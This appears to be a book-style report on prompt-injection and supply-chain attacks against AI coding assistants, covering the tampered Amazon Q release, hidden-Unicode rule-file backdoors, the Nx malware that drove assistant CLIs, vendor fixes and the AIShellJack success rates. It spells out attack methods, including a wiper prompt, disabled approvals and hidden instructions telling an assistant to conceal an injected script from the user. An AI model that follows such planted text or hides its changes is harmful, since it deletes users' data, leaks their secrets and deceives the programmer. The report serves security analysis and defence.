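Most of the attacks described so far worked because a model gave a stranger's text too much authority. In July 2025, however, an intruder changed the code of Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, and AWS sent the change to users in an official update. Training a model to rank its sources gives little protection against this, because the malicious instruction comes from a source the model has learned to obey.

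### How the code got into Amazon Q

The Amazon Q extension for VS Code is open source, so its code and much of its history are public on GitHub. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, used public records of GitHub activity to date each step in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. A commit is a saved change in a project's history, and all times are in UTC:

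- 13 July, 07:52: An account called lkmanka58 opens an issue that calls Amazon Q deceptive.
- 13 July, 20:10: The same account commits the malicious prompt, placing it in what looks like a backup copy of one of the extension's source files.
- 13 July, 20:30: The account changes the script that packages the extension, so that the script downloads this copy and uses it in place of the real file.
- 17 July, 20:29: AWS releases version 1.84.0, which includes the change.
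- 18 July, 23:21: AWS's developers open a pull request to remove it. Three people review the request, which is unusual for this project.
- 19 July, 03:58: AWS releases version 1.85.0.
- 23 July, 14:02: The news site 404 Media breaks the story.

The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files, starting in the home folder. It then told the assistant to use any AWS login profiles it found on the machine to delete cloud servers, stored data and user accounts.

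The intruder tried to avoid notice. The prompt never entered the project's main branch, and the packaging script fetched it only when AWS built a version for release, so ordinary tests wouldn't have found it. The change to the script had the same description as a harmless change by another developer. Bargury also pointed out to The Stack that 13 July was a Sunday.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reported more than 964,000 installs on the extension's VS Code Marketplace page. That figure covers every install since the extension first appeared, and AWS hasn't said how many people received version 1.84.0, which was the newest version for about 31 hours. Koi's *Amazon's AI assistant almost nuked a million developers' production environments* says the malicious version was active for five days, but that count starts with the commit, four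 days before users could download it.

AWS published bulletin AWS-2025-015 on the evening of 23 July, US time, four days after the fix and after the press had reported the story. In the first version, as quoted by SC Media, AWS said only that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved change. The 25 July version, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), says that the malicious code went out with the extension. It identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-8217 and tells users to remove version 1.84.0, which AWS had withdrawn. The intruder claimed to be testing whether Amazon would admit its poor security, and the journalist Kevin McLaughlin wrote that if so, AWS had failed the test.

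### What the intruder and AWS say about the break-in

The intruder told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access". According to quotations in mbgsec (2025), Bargury's blog, they received "admin credentials on a silver platter" in return, which makes it sound as if somebody at AWS had granted them access.

In a second bulletin, AWS-2025-016, AWS (2025) says the intruder stole a GitHub token through CodeBuild, the service AWS uses to compile and package its software. CodeBuild could start a build automatically when someone submitted a pull request. The build ran the submitted code on a machine that held the token, and the code could read the token from the machine's memory. The token was for two projects, the AWS Toolkit for VS Code (which includes Amazon Q) and a programming library for Microsoft's .NET. It should only have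 let CodeBuild do its job, but AWS had also given it permission to change the code.

The two accounts are mostly consistent, since in both an outsider gets credentials by submitting a pull request. AWS's version is more convincing on the details. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had shown AWS that the technique worked, and while investigating their report, AWS found that the intruder had used it.

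Nobody outside AWS has been able to examine the pull request that took the token. Bargury searched the June records for activity by lkmanka58 in the project and found none, but the intruder may have used a different account. In a follow-up, mbgsec (2025) reports no deleted pull requests from June either. That doesn't rule out a malicious pull request, because an attacker can leave the pull request in place and erase only the malicious commit after the build has run, as The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* describes. The lkmanka58 account and its projects are no longer on GitHub, which makes the rest of the story harder to check.

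| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| An outsider's prompt shipped in version 1.84.0 | AWS, the intruder and the public code history |
| The outsider got in through a pull request | AWS and the intruder, though nobody has published the request |
| The code read a token from a build machine's memory | AWS, using a technique that outside researchers had demonstrated |
| The code couldn't have worked | AWS and the intruder |
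| The intruder broke it deliberately, as a warning | The intruder only |
| No customer lost anything | AWS only, though no victim has been named |

The claim about motive deserves some doubt. The complaint that lkmanka58 posted on the morning of the attack accused Amazon Q of advertising functions that didn't exist, rather than raising a security concern, so an ordinary grudge may have played a part.

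AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing, but it doesn't say where the error was. The Stack reports that people could see the faulty prompt "executing on customer endpoints". *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports similar claims from users, who saw no damage. One possible explanation is that the extension started a command containing the prompt, but the command failed before any model received the text. Security software could still have recorded the attempt.

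Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, argued that the company couldn't know whether customers were unharmed. The prompt told the assistant to log its deletions in a file on the victim's machine, where AWS couldn't see it. But AWS says it inspected the code, which is better evidence than a lack of complaints because an error that stops a program from running would normally do so in every copy. AWS also published a hash (a digital fingerprint) of version 1.84.0, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm that it is genuine and test the claim. AWS would have settled the matter more easily by publishing its analysis.

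Bargury told The Stack that the CodeBuild weakness had affected more projects than the two AWS named. AWS hasn't confirmed this, but in January 2026 its *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* disclosed a different mistake in how four other AWS projects decided whose pull requests to build. ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could’ve caused supply chain chaos* reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz had used this mistake to obtain credentials with administrator rights over several AWS projects.

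### A request in the user's name

Zenity Labs and Koi both describe the malicious code from the public commits. The code made the extension start Amazon Q's command-line tool, a separate program that runs in a terminal, and gave it the prompt as its task, rather than adding the prompt to the conversation in the editor's chat window. It also turned on an auto-approve setting for all tools and told the program not to ask the user anything. An early version of AWS's bulletin, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, also said that the commit targeted the command-line tool.

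Because of this design, people who had installed the extension but not the command-line tool would probably have been safe even if the code had contained no errors. Where the tool was installed, the model would have received the prompt where it normally receives the programmer's own request.

The Amazon Q prompt would have arrived with the user's authority, whereas a planted GitHub issue ranks lowest because it is tool output. Unless the vendor's own instructions forbade mass deletion, no higher-ranked instruction conflicted with the prompt, so even a model perfectly trained to follow the ranking could have started deleting files. Role labels are unreliable when an intruder controls the software that assigns them, as happened here.

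The model could still refuse a request this destructive, whoever made it. A rule against deleting anything would be too broad, since programmers delete files all the time, many automated jobs remove temporary cloud servers after a test, and someone might want to wipe a laptop before selling it. But a request to erase a person's files along with every cloud resource that the machine's logins can reach is unusual enough for a model to check with the user first. Here the code had turned interaction off, so the model couldn't check, and the safe choice would have been to stop.

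Nobody knows whether Amazon Q would have refused to follow the malicious instructions. If AWS is right about the syntax error, the model never processed them, so the lack of damage is not evidence about its training. The attack "worked", as Koi's article claims, only in the sense that it got the code into an official release.

It is also unclear how much a refusal would have helped. The intruder could already make the extension start programs on users' machines, so a short conventional script could have deleted the same files without relying on a model. Matt Moore of the software-security firm Chainguard told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem" but "the bait", and blamed poorly managed credentials and missing safeguards around the code. Koi thinks the assistant made the attack worse, because a model can explore an unfamiliar machine and use any logins it finds, while an ordinary program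 does only what its author planned.

Moore's view fits this incident better than Koi's. Koi has a point about flexibility, but searching for login profiles is easy to program in advance. Either a token without permission to change code or a rule against automatically building strangers' pull requests would have stopped the intruder. AWS has since added protection to CodeBuild against reading tokens from memory. It still advises customers not to run automatic builds on untrusted pull requests, because the submitted code can reach anything else on the build machine.

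### Rule files that the project supplies

An attacker can reach a trusted source without breaking into a vendor. Rule files belong to the project, and programmers often copy them from public collections or starter templates. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) of the security firm Pillar showed how an attacker could use such a file. Pillar published the report in March 2025 and called the technique the "Rules File Backdoor".

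Pillar wrote a rule file that appeared to contain ordinary advice about web pages but also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When a researcher asked Cursor's agent for a simple page in "HTML only", the agent added a script from a site that an attacker would control and didn't mention the script in its reply. Pillar showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement. According to SC Media, it also called the script company policy and told the assistant not to mention it to the user. Presenting the script as policy makes the attack harder for a model to recognise than a plain order to steal something, because real rule files contain company policies, some of which require particular scripts.

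In this demonstration the damage would come later than in the attacks on settings files. The assistant wrote a web page, and the attacker's script would run only when somebody opened it, perhaps after the programmer had published it for thousands of visitors. A rule file also stays in the project, where it can affect every team member's requests until someone removes it, and anyone who copies the project copies the file too. Pillar's demonstrations were proofs of concept, and the firm names no victims. It doesn't say how often the attack succeeded or which models it tested.

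Ranking instructions by source could have helped more here than with Amazon Q. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the user's own words outrank a rule file. A request for "HTML only" arguably rules out a script, so a careful model would have detected the conflict. There would have been no conflict if the user had just asked for a web page.

The instruction to keep quiet is a better warning sign. A coding standard may well require the assistant to add a script, but there is hardly any legitimate reason to hide the script from the programmer who asked for the page. A model trained never to conceal its changes from the user would have exposed this attack even if it had followed the rest of the file, and the programmer could then have removed the script.

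Neither vendor accepted that it had a vulnerability. Cursor replied on 6 March 2025 that the risk was the user's responsibility, and kept to this position two days later after Pillar sent more evidence. GitHub answered on 12 March that users must review the suggestions they accept from Copilot. This is reasonable for a suggestion of a few lines, but for a page of generated code it assumes that the programmer will spot one extra line.

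On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. Pillar had found that the hidden characters didn't show up when people reviewed pull requests there. The warning won't help someone who downloads a rule file from another site, and it won't catch a malicious rule written in visible English that looks like any other company policy.

### The Nx compromise

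On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that JavaScript programmers use to build their projects. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts its downloads at 4.6 million a week. The malware was already running on a victim's machine when it searched for coding assistants and gave them tasks, so this time the assistants weren't how the attackers got in.

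*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for the Nx team, traces it to an automated check in the project's GitHub repository. The check inserted the title of each pull request into a command without making it safe, so an attacker could run commands by putting them in a title. The attackers used this to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The versions they published stayed on npm for four hours.

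Installing one of these versions started a script, which worked as follows:

1. It collected GitHub and npm tokens and other secrets from the machine using ordinary code.
2. It checked whether the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q were installed.
3. It started any it found with their permission checks turned off, and asked them to list files that might contain something valuable.
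4. It uploaded the secrets, along with the files on the list, to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

The script also changed the victim's terminal settings so that opening a new window would shut the computer down.

Nx is a borderline case of prompt injection. A commercial assistant did follow an outsider's text as an instruction, but the malware acted as the user and made the whole request itself, rather than planting text in something the assistant was reading for its user. Willison's definition requires a trusted request to be mixed with untrusted material, and that didn't happen here. The Amazon Q code was built in much the same way, differing mainly in that it came inside the assistant's own extension. Both incidents are closer to ordinary supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before it reaches its users, than to the planted issues and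 comments of earlier cases.

Unlike the Amazon Q incident, the Nx attack caused confirmed harm to many people. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed publicly. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets, about half of which still worked when the firm checked. GitHub took the repositories down on 27 August, but Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) says they had been public for about eight hours by then.

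Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, belonging to at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. At the end of August, someone used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 more from one organisation.

The assistants contributed little to the harm. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in about 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded with their help, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets. The ordinary code in the first step had already collected the GitHub tokens that made the second wave possible.

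### What the assistants did when malware asked

The Nx attack offers some evidence on the question the Amazon Q code left open, because real assistants received a malicious request that appeared to come from their user. Wiz reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. GitGuardian found that of 366 machines on which the malware had called an assistant, only 95 (26%) contained the list the attackers wanted.

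Refusals account for only some of the other 74% of cases. GitGuardian says many assistants refused, and some explained that the request looked like an attempt to harvest credentials. Wiz also found many failures with more ordinary causes, such as expired logins, accounts with no credit left and faulty MCP settings. Even when an assistant followed the instructions, it often searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

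The attackers changed the wording of their request at least twice. One version claimed that the assistant was taking part in an authorised security test. Wiz links this claim to refusals, so it seems to have made at least some of the models more likely to refuse.

We can't infer from these refusal rates how Amazon Q would have responded to an order to delete everything. The Nx request was much milder. It asked only for a list of file locations, which a programmer might want when tidying up a computer, and two of its three versions told the assistant not to read the files or to read them only as far as necessary. Ordinary code that was never given to the model carried out the theft afterwards. A model that judges requests by their likely harm should recognise mass deletion more easily, but an attacker can often divide a harmful job so that the model's part looks innocent.

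Wiz's figures for installed software also give a rough idea of how far the Amazon Q prompt could have spread. Only about 5% of the Nx victims had Amazon Q's command-line tool, which the malicious code needed. The share was probably higher among people with Amazon's extension, but many of them must have lacked the tool too.

Limits outside the models also stopped some of the Nx searches. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because the tool couldn't, by default, read outside its working folder. Some attempts with Claude failed because the user had never approved the mode that skips permission checks. But such limits are less dependable against malware than against a planted issue, because malware running with the user's privileges can often change the settings that impose them.

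## What did vendors change, and did the flaws come back?

The table lists the main cases in order of publication. The report dates for Claude Code and for Amazon Q's command flaw come from Rehberger's (2025) slides for a December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs*.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Effect shown | What the repair changed | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat in VS Code, images | 25 Feb 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | June 2024 | Chat history leaked | Rendering | None named |
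| Copilot and Cursor, rule files | By 6 March 2025 | Not fixed | March 2025 | Script added to a web page unannounced | Nothing in the assistants; GitHub's website shows a warning | None named |
| GitLab Duo, images | Feb 2025 | By 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Private code leaked | Rendering | None named |
| GitHub MCP server | – | No patch; optional limit in Dec 2025 | 26 May 2025 | Private details published | Permissions | None named |
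| Amazon Q, tampered release | Found by 18 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | Malicious prompt shipped to users | Credentials | None named; AWS says no customer lost anything |
| Cursor, CurXecute | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | Command run | Confirmation | None named |
| Claude Code, network commands | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 Aug 2025 | Secrets leaked | Confirmation | None named |
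| Copilot agent mode, settings | 29 June 2025 | 12 Aug 2025 (fuller fix in VS Code 11 Sept) | 12 Aug 2025 | Command run | Confirmation | None named |
| Amazon Q, pre-approved commands | 5 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Aug 2025 | Command run | Confirmation | None named |
| Kiro, settings | July 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | Command run | Confirmation | None named |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub, CamoLeak | June 2025 | By 14 Aug 2025 | 8 Oct 2025 | Private code and secrets leaked | Rendering | None named |

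The Nx attack of August 2025 did have many confirmed victims. It isn't in the table because the attackers got in through a build tool and didn't need a flaw in any assistant.

### What the repairs changed

In five of the 11 cases, the vendor made the assistant ask for confirmation more often, though for Cursor this is inferred from the official record, which lists a missing approval as the cause. In three others, vendors set stricter rules about what a reply can display. GitHub gave its MCP server an optional limit on whose text an agent can read. AWS removed the intruder's code from Amazon Q and made it harder to steal credentials from its build service. In the rule-file case, neither vendor changed its assistant.

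None of these vendors announced retraining a model to fix the flaws. The closest claim is Legit Security's statement that GitLab had fixed both the prompt injection in Duo and the display flaw, but a press report contradicts that statement.

The count is still weak evidence that vendors neglected training. They announce patches because users often have to install them, but they say little about what goes into a model's training data. A developer could train a model on a reported attack without telling anyone. Patches are also quicker to release than new models, which usually take months and arrive with many other changes. In the four 2025 cases with exact dates for both the report and the first fix, the fix came after 11 days (Claude Code), 12 days (Amazon Q), 22 days (Cursor) and 44 days (Copilot's agent mode). A company that builds its assistant on somebody else's model can change only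 the software.

Researchers also tend to find the kind of fault they look for. *Takedown* (2025), an academic audit of eight widely used coding agents, examined the agents' workflows and how their components interact. It found 15 security issues and traced them to insufficient policies and programming mistakes, causes that an audit with this focus was likely to find.

One flaw is documented as unfixed at the model level. Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, and according to Rehberger, Google was first told about this in February 2024. He wrote in December 2025 that Google still hadn't addressed it in the model or the API, so products built on Gemini inherited the problem.

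Amp and Amazon Q Developer handle hidden text in their own software, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. Many other applications delete the invisible characters before the model receives the text. This is a good fix because source code rarely needs those characters and deleting them doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But each vendor has to do it separately, whereas Google could do it once for everyone.

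### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger published 29 posts in a series called The Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 15 products, 12 of them coding agents, including several that aren't in the table, such as ChatGPT Codex, Devin, Google's Jules, Windsurf and Cline. Every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, according to *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), his announcement of the series.

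Five products account for 16 of the posts, four of which are about Windsurf. One aim of the series, according to its website, was to draw attention to vendors who don't respond, so the number of posts doesn't make Windsurf the least secure of the five.

The paper that followed, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), counts over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. "Previously unknown" is slightly overstated, because Microsoft was already tracking the Copilot settings flaw, and Willison notes that another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported the flaw in Anthropic's file-system server.

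Rehberger gives no total for the number fixed. He says that many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored reports for months and a few stopped answering altogether. His accounts record fixes for Amp, Claude Code, Copilot, Amazon Q and Kiro, and for one image leak in ChatGPT. Three vendors never told him whether they would fix anything:

- Cognition, the maker of Devin, received his reports on 6 April 2025 and acknowledged them within days. More than 120 days later, it still hadn't answered his follow-up questions, according to *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*.
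- Windsurf acknowledged his reports of 30 May within days but didn't answer later questions. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* mentions that the company had recently lost its chief executive and core members of its team.
- Cline received his reports on 29 May. After 35 days without a response, someone filed a public issue saying that nobody was reading the security reports. The project closed the issue the same day, but Embrace The Red's *Cline* says no discussion of a fix followed.

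Other researchers had similar trouble. On 5 September, Tenable (2025) suggested to Windsurf that its web-reading tool should require approval, as Rehberger had also recommended. Tenable was still asking for an update in October. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes a flaw that the security firm reported to Cline on 27 August and published on 18 November. Cyber Security News says Cline's team didn't respond to repeated attempts to coordinate.

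Cognition now promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours, according to its *Security* page, last updated in May 2026. That doesn't address the problem Rehberger had in 2025, when he had received an acknowledgement but was waiting to hear about a fix.

Halfway through the series, Willison thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would make the tools much less useful. That explanation fits Devin, whose users want it to run commands and browse the web on its own, but not the data leaks through images in Windsurf and Cline, which Rehberger described later that month. Both products loaded images from untrusted servers, and few programmers need those images in a coding chat. GitHub had closed the same leak in Copilot Chat more than a year earlier.

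The series therefore shows flaws returning in one sense, because fixing one product did not protect its competitors. Rehberger made the same point in his last post with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spread between code projects through coding agents. It contained separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro, each using a flaw that let an attacker run commands. The vendors fixed these flaws that summer. Rehberger added an approval step to keep the virus under control, and it spread only to demonstration projects.

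### Did the repairs hold?

None of the later disclosures described here shows a patch failing to stop the attack it was meant to stop. Most achieve the same effect as the original attack by a route the vendor had overlooked.

Cursor's case is the closest to a failed patch. In the summer of 2025, Cursor closed a gap in its protection of configuration files that CurXecute had exploited. AI Productivity describes a later flaw, CVE-2025-59944, in which Cursor's file protection mishandled capital letters. Some operating systems treat names that differ only in capitals as the same file, so a check that treats them as different can miss a protected file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. The idea behind the protection was sound both times, but its implementation had gaps.

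The largest collection of later flaws came from Ari Marzuk (also spelled Marzouk), whom Microsoft had credited for reporting the Copilot settings flaw. In December 2025, he published under the name IDEsaster more than 30 vulnerabilities found over six months, 24 of them with CVE numbers. According to The Hacker News (2025), they affected every AI code editor he tested, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro and Copilot.

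Marzuk thinks vendors forget about the editor underneath the assistant. They assume its features are safe because those features have existed for years, but an agent that follows planted text can use them in ways no ordinary user would. He describes three kinds of attack:

- **Leaking data through a file.** The agent reads a private file, then writes a data file that names a web address for its schema, a description of how the data should look. The editor fetches the schema automatically, and the address carries the private data out. This affected Copilot, Cursor, Kiro and Claude Code, among others.
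- **Changing which program the editor runs.** Some settings tell the editor where to find a helper program. The agent changes one to point to the attacker's program.
- **Overriding settings through a workspace file.** This kind of file can hold settings for several project folders at once, and the agent uses it to make the editor run code.

The first attack works like the image leaks and has the same effect, but the request comes from the editor, so a fix to the chat window can't stop it.

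For Copilot, the second has the same CVE number as the auto-approve flaw that Rehberger reported in June 2025. Marzuk's collection therefore partly overlaps with the cases in the table, and not all of his 24 CVEs are flaws that appeared after the summer's repairs.

The third attack has its own CVE number for Copilot, CVE-2025-64660. VS Code's September rule for files whose names begin with a dot would not have caught it on its own, because workspace file names don't have to begin with one. The Hacker News adds that, by default, agents write to files inside the workspace without asking, so neither the second nor the third attack requires any action from the user.

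Microsoft published two more flaws on 11 November 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62449* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the Copilot Chat extension that let a file path lead outside its intended folder. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.8 and is fixed in version 0.32.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) describes a VS Code flaw with a score of 5.0. The software didn't properly check the model's output, so an attacker could bypass a security feature. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the VS Code flaw and that exploitation was less likely, and lists the same status for the Copilot Chat flaw.

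The VS Code flaw affected versions before 1.105.0, including 1.104, which had introduced the September confirmation for sensitive files. The notice doesn't identify which security feature failed, so the flaw may have been in the new confirmation or somewhere else. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists 1.0.0 as the first affected version, but that version came out in 2016, years before Copilot. The range looks like a default, so it doesn't show when the flaw began.

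Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Copilot Chat added the name of a file to the user's prompt, and that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes followed an instruction in the name. Role labels couldn't help because Copilot Chat had put a stranger's text in the programmer's own message.

Claude Code, Amazon Q and later Cline each made the mistake of treating a network command as safe. In Cline, this led to the flaw that Mindgard reported in August 2025. In February 2026, PromptArmor found a similar problem in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal.

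The 2026 disclosures about AWS's build service and Kiro's approvals also concern new flaws rather than the return of old ones.

The security firm Expel tracks 50 CVEs associated with Claude, but a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that repairs are getting worse. Researchers find more flaws when they examine a product more closely, and some vendors issue CVE numbers more readily than others.

Some of the new flaws don't involve prompt injection. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex CLI started any MCP server listed in a project's configuration without the user's approval, so anyone who could change that configuration could run commands on the user's machine. The attack didn't require a model to follow planted text, so training models to ignore such text wouldn't prevent it.

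### Should users have known better?

Vendors were most willing to accept reports that showed their software failing to enforce a limit they had promised. Microsoft credited the people who reported the Copilot settings flaw, and Anthropic rated the Claude Code leak as high severity.

Vendors were less receptive to reports about products that had worked as designed. In an earlier test, Rehberger got Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a desktop, to download and run a program from a web page. Anthropic closed his report as "informative," saying its disclaimer already covered the risk. Rehberger concluded that customers and developers would have to protect themselves.

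PromptArmor showed that an instruction planted in a project's README could make Copilot CLI download and run malware without asking the user for approval. GitHub confirmed the finding within a day but closed the report, calling it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". GitHub said it might make the tool stricter in future.

PromptArmor replies in *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* that GitHub promises in its documentation that the agent will ask for approval before opening an outside address. The researchers had checked that the approval dialog appeared for an ordinary request, so the attack bypassed a working control. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI vendors, and the published flaw affects only macOS, but GitHub didn't dispute the result. In the reply that PromptArmor quotes, GitHub doesn't explain why the risk is small.

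GitHub has treated similar flaws in the same tool as vulnerabilities. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Github/Copilot package* lists two from 2026 that let an attacker run code. In one, commands that looked read-only could write files. Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In @github/copilot* names README files as a possible source of that attack. GitHub fixed the flaw by adding three layers of checks. GitHub may have had a good reason to judge PromptArmor's report differently, but the effect on a user would have been much the same.

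In January 2026, a member of the VS Code team made a broader argument about users' responsibility, after Jamf Threat Labs described real attackers who gave programmers malicious projects, often as part of a fake job application. When someone opens a project, VS Code asks whether they trust its authors. If they say yes, VS Code could automatically run commands from the project's task file. An injected instruction could make Copilot write to the same file, but these attackers wrote the file themselves, so they didn't need an assistant.

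Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* reports the debate on Hacker News. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team said the trust question exists to prevent this attack, and that anyone unsure about a project can open it in restricted mode. He argued that turning off automatic tasks wouldn't protect people who trust a malicious project, because many other features also run its code. He wrote that at some point "it's really on the user" not to dismiss the warning.

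Critics replied that people click through such warnings without understanding them. One critic had used VS Code for years and still didn't know exactly what restricted mode meant. Imms defended the warning's wording but accepted some of the criticism. He said the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109, and suggested that temporary folders should open in restricted mode without asking the user.

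His argument is reasonable for a project sent by a stranger, since the user gets a clear warning and a safer alternative, but it is much weaker for prompt injection. In the dialog, users say whether they trust the people who wrote the project, and most programmers can truthfully say yes about their own. But weeks later the assistant may read an issue, web page or Slack message from a stranger, whom the dialog didn't cover.

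Marzuk recommends that users open only trusted projects in AI editors and check outside sources for hidden instructions. He also wants vendors to give their tools as little access as possible and run commands in a sandbox. *Agentic ProbLLMs* is more critical, arguing that the industry is normalizing insecure design while shifting responsibility to users.

Checking sources by hand is a lot to ask of people who use an assistant to avoid reading everything themselves. Imms acknowledged that AI had made the problem harder, since a malicious project might now contain nothing more suspicious than an instruction in a text file. He agreed with commenters who wanted sandboxing and said an early version was already available as an option in VS Code's preview edition.

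## How often do injections succeed against trained models?

Published exploits don't show how often injections succeed against trained models, because researchers seldom report the attempts that failed. They have little reason to, since a vendor needs only one working example to find a fault. Products that resisted every attempt are also missing from the record, because there was nothing to disclose.

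Michael Stepankin, who tested VS Code for GitHub, wrote that models often didn't follow malicious instructions in an issue right away, and that an attacker had to revise the text before they would. GitHub doesn't say how many versions he tried.

Even with a full count, the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of an injection. The first 19 fail and the last works every time. The success rate is 5% per version but 100% for the finished attack. The first figure reflects the attacker's effort, and the second reflects the danger to later victims. Disclosures usually describe the finished attack, so they tend to make models look defenceless.

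To measure a rate properly, someone has to choose the attacks in advance, run all of them and count the failures.

### AIShellJack: 314 attacks on Cursor and Copilot

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injections against Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Their test system, AIShellJack, has 314 injected texts, each containing an instruction to perform an action on a Linux computer. The actions come from an open library of tests for security software and cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they can reach a system.

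The researchers put these texts in five rule files from a popular public collection and matched each file with an open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines, written in TypeScript, Python, C++ or JavaScript. In each of the 2,826 tests, the system opened the project, asked the assistant to reorganise the code according to the rules, gave it three minutes to respond and logged every command it ran.

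Cursor's Auto mode, in which the product picks the model, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. The researchers compared specific models on the TypeScript project only:

| Model | Success rate in Cursor | Success rate in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor (Auto mode) | 83.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 41.1% |

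The paper gives both figures for Gemini in Cursor. The lower one is more likely to be right, because it and the paper's figures for the different kinds of failure add up to about 100%.

These results don't establish which model is safer. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks than Gemini in Cursor, but fewer in Copilot. The attack success rate was lower in Copilot than in Cursor by 17 percentage points for Claude and by at least 32 for Gemini, so the choice of editor mattered more than the choice between these two models. Both editors are closed products, and the experiment can't isolate the cause. Copilot may present rule files differently, give the model stricter standing instructions, or run fewer commands that the user didn't request.

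Success also varied with the action. In Cursor's Auto mode, averaged over the five projects, the rates for some of the main categories were:

- 91.1% for discovery, which means finding out about the machine and its files
- 77.0% for collecting data
- 68.2% for getting at passwords and other credentials
- 62.7% for persistence, meaning changes that would help an attacker keep access
- 55.6% for sending data out

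The last figure is the least certain because it comes from only nine attacks per project, of which between two and seven worked. Still, the order is plausible. A coding assistant lists files and inspects its environment all the time, so an injected request to do so hardly stands out, whereas sending data to an unknown server is seldom part of reorganising code.

### What the AIShellJack rates measure

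Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a recognisable part of the intended command, even if it didn't finish. A program judged this by comparing the command that ran with the one expected. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program was 99.1% accurate and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything the injected text asked. Applying that share to Cursor's 83.4% success rate gives a rate of about 75% for completed attacks.

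The researchers turned on the assistants' auto-approve settings and left the list of forbidden commands empty, so the rates don't apply to a programmer who reads and approves each command. But approval wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attacks. In another 314 tests, the researchers used injected text to ask the assistant to write the harmful command into the project's source code. The assistant complied in 277 (88.2%), and a programmer who later ran the program would have run the command too.

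Each test ran only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a side experiment with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded as the researchers varied the user's request, a range that could also be chance with so few attacks. Varying the wording of the injected text had a much larger effect, with between 0 and 19 succeeding. The headline rates therefore describe one way of writing an injection. Many clumsier attempts would fail, and the researchers think better-disguised instructions could achieve more than theirs did.

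The rates are also limited evidence about model-level training because the injections were in rule files. Rule files have some legitimate authority, and in the main tests the user explicitly asked the assistant to follow them. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant will question a harmful instruction from a source it normally trusts, not whether it ignores instructions in tool output. Success rates for injections in tool output could be quite different.

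Liu, Zhao and colleagues later gave the overall range as 41% to 84% in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) and called the problem a "fundamental architectural flaw". They blamed the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in the model's context, but the experiment is weak evidence for that because the rule file would probably be on the trusted side of such a boundary.

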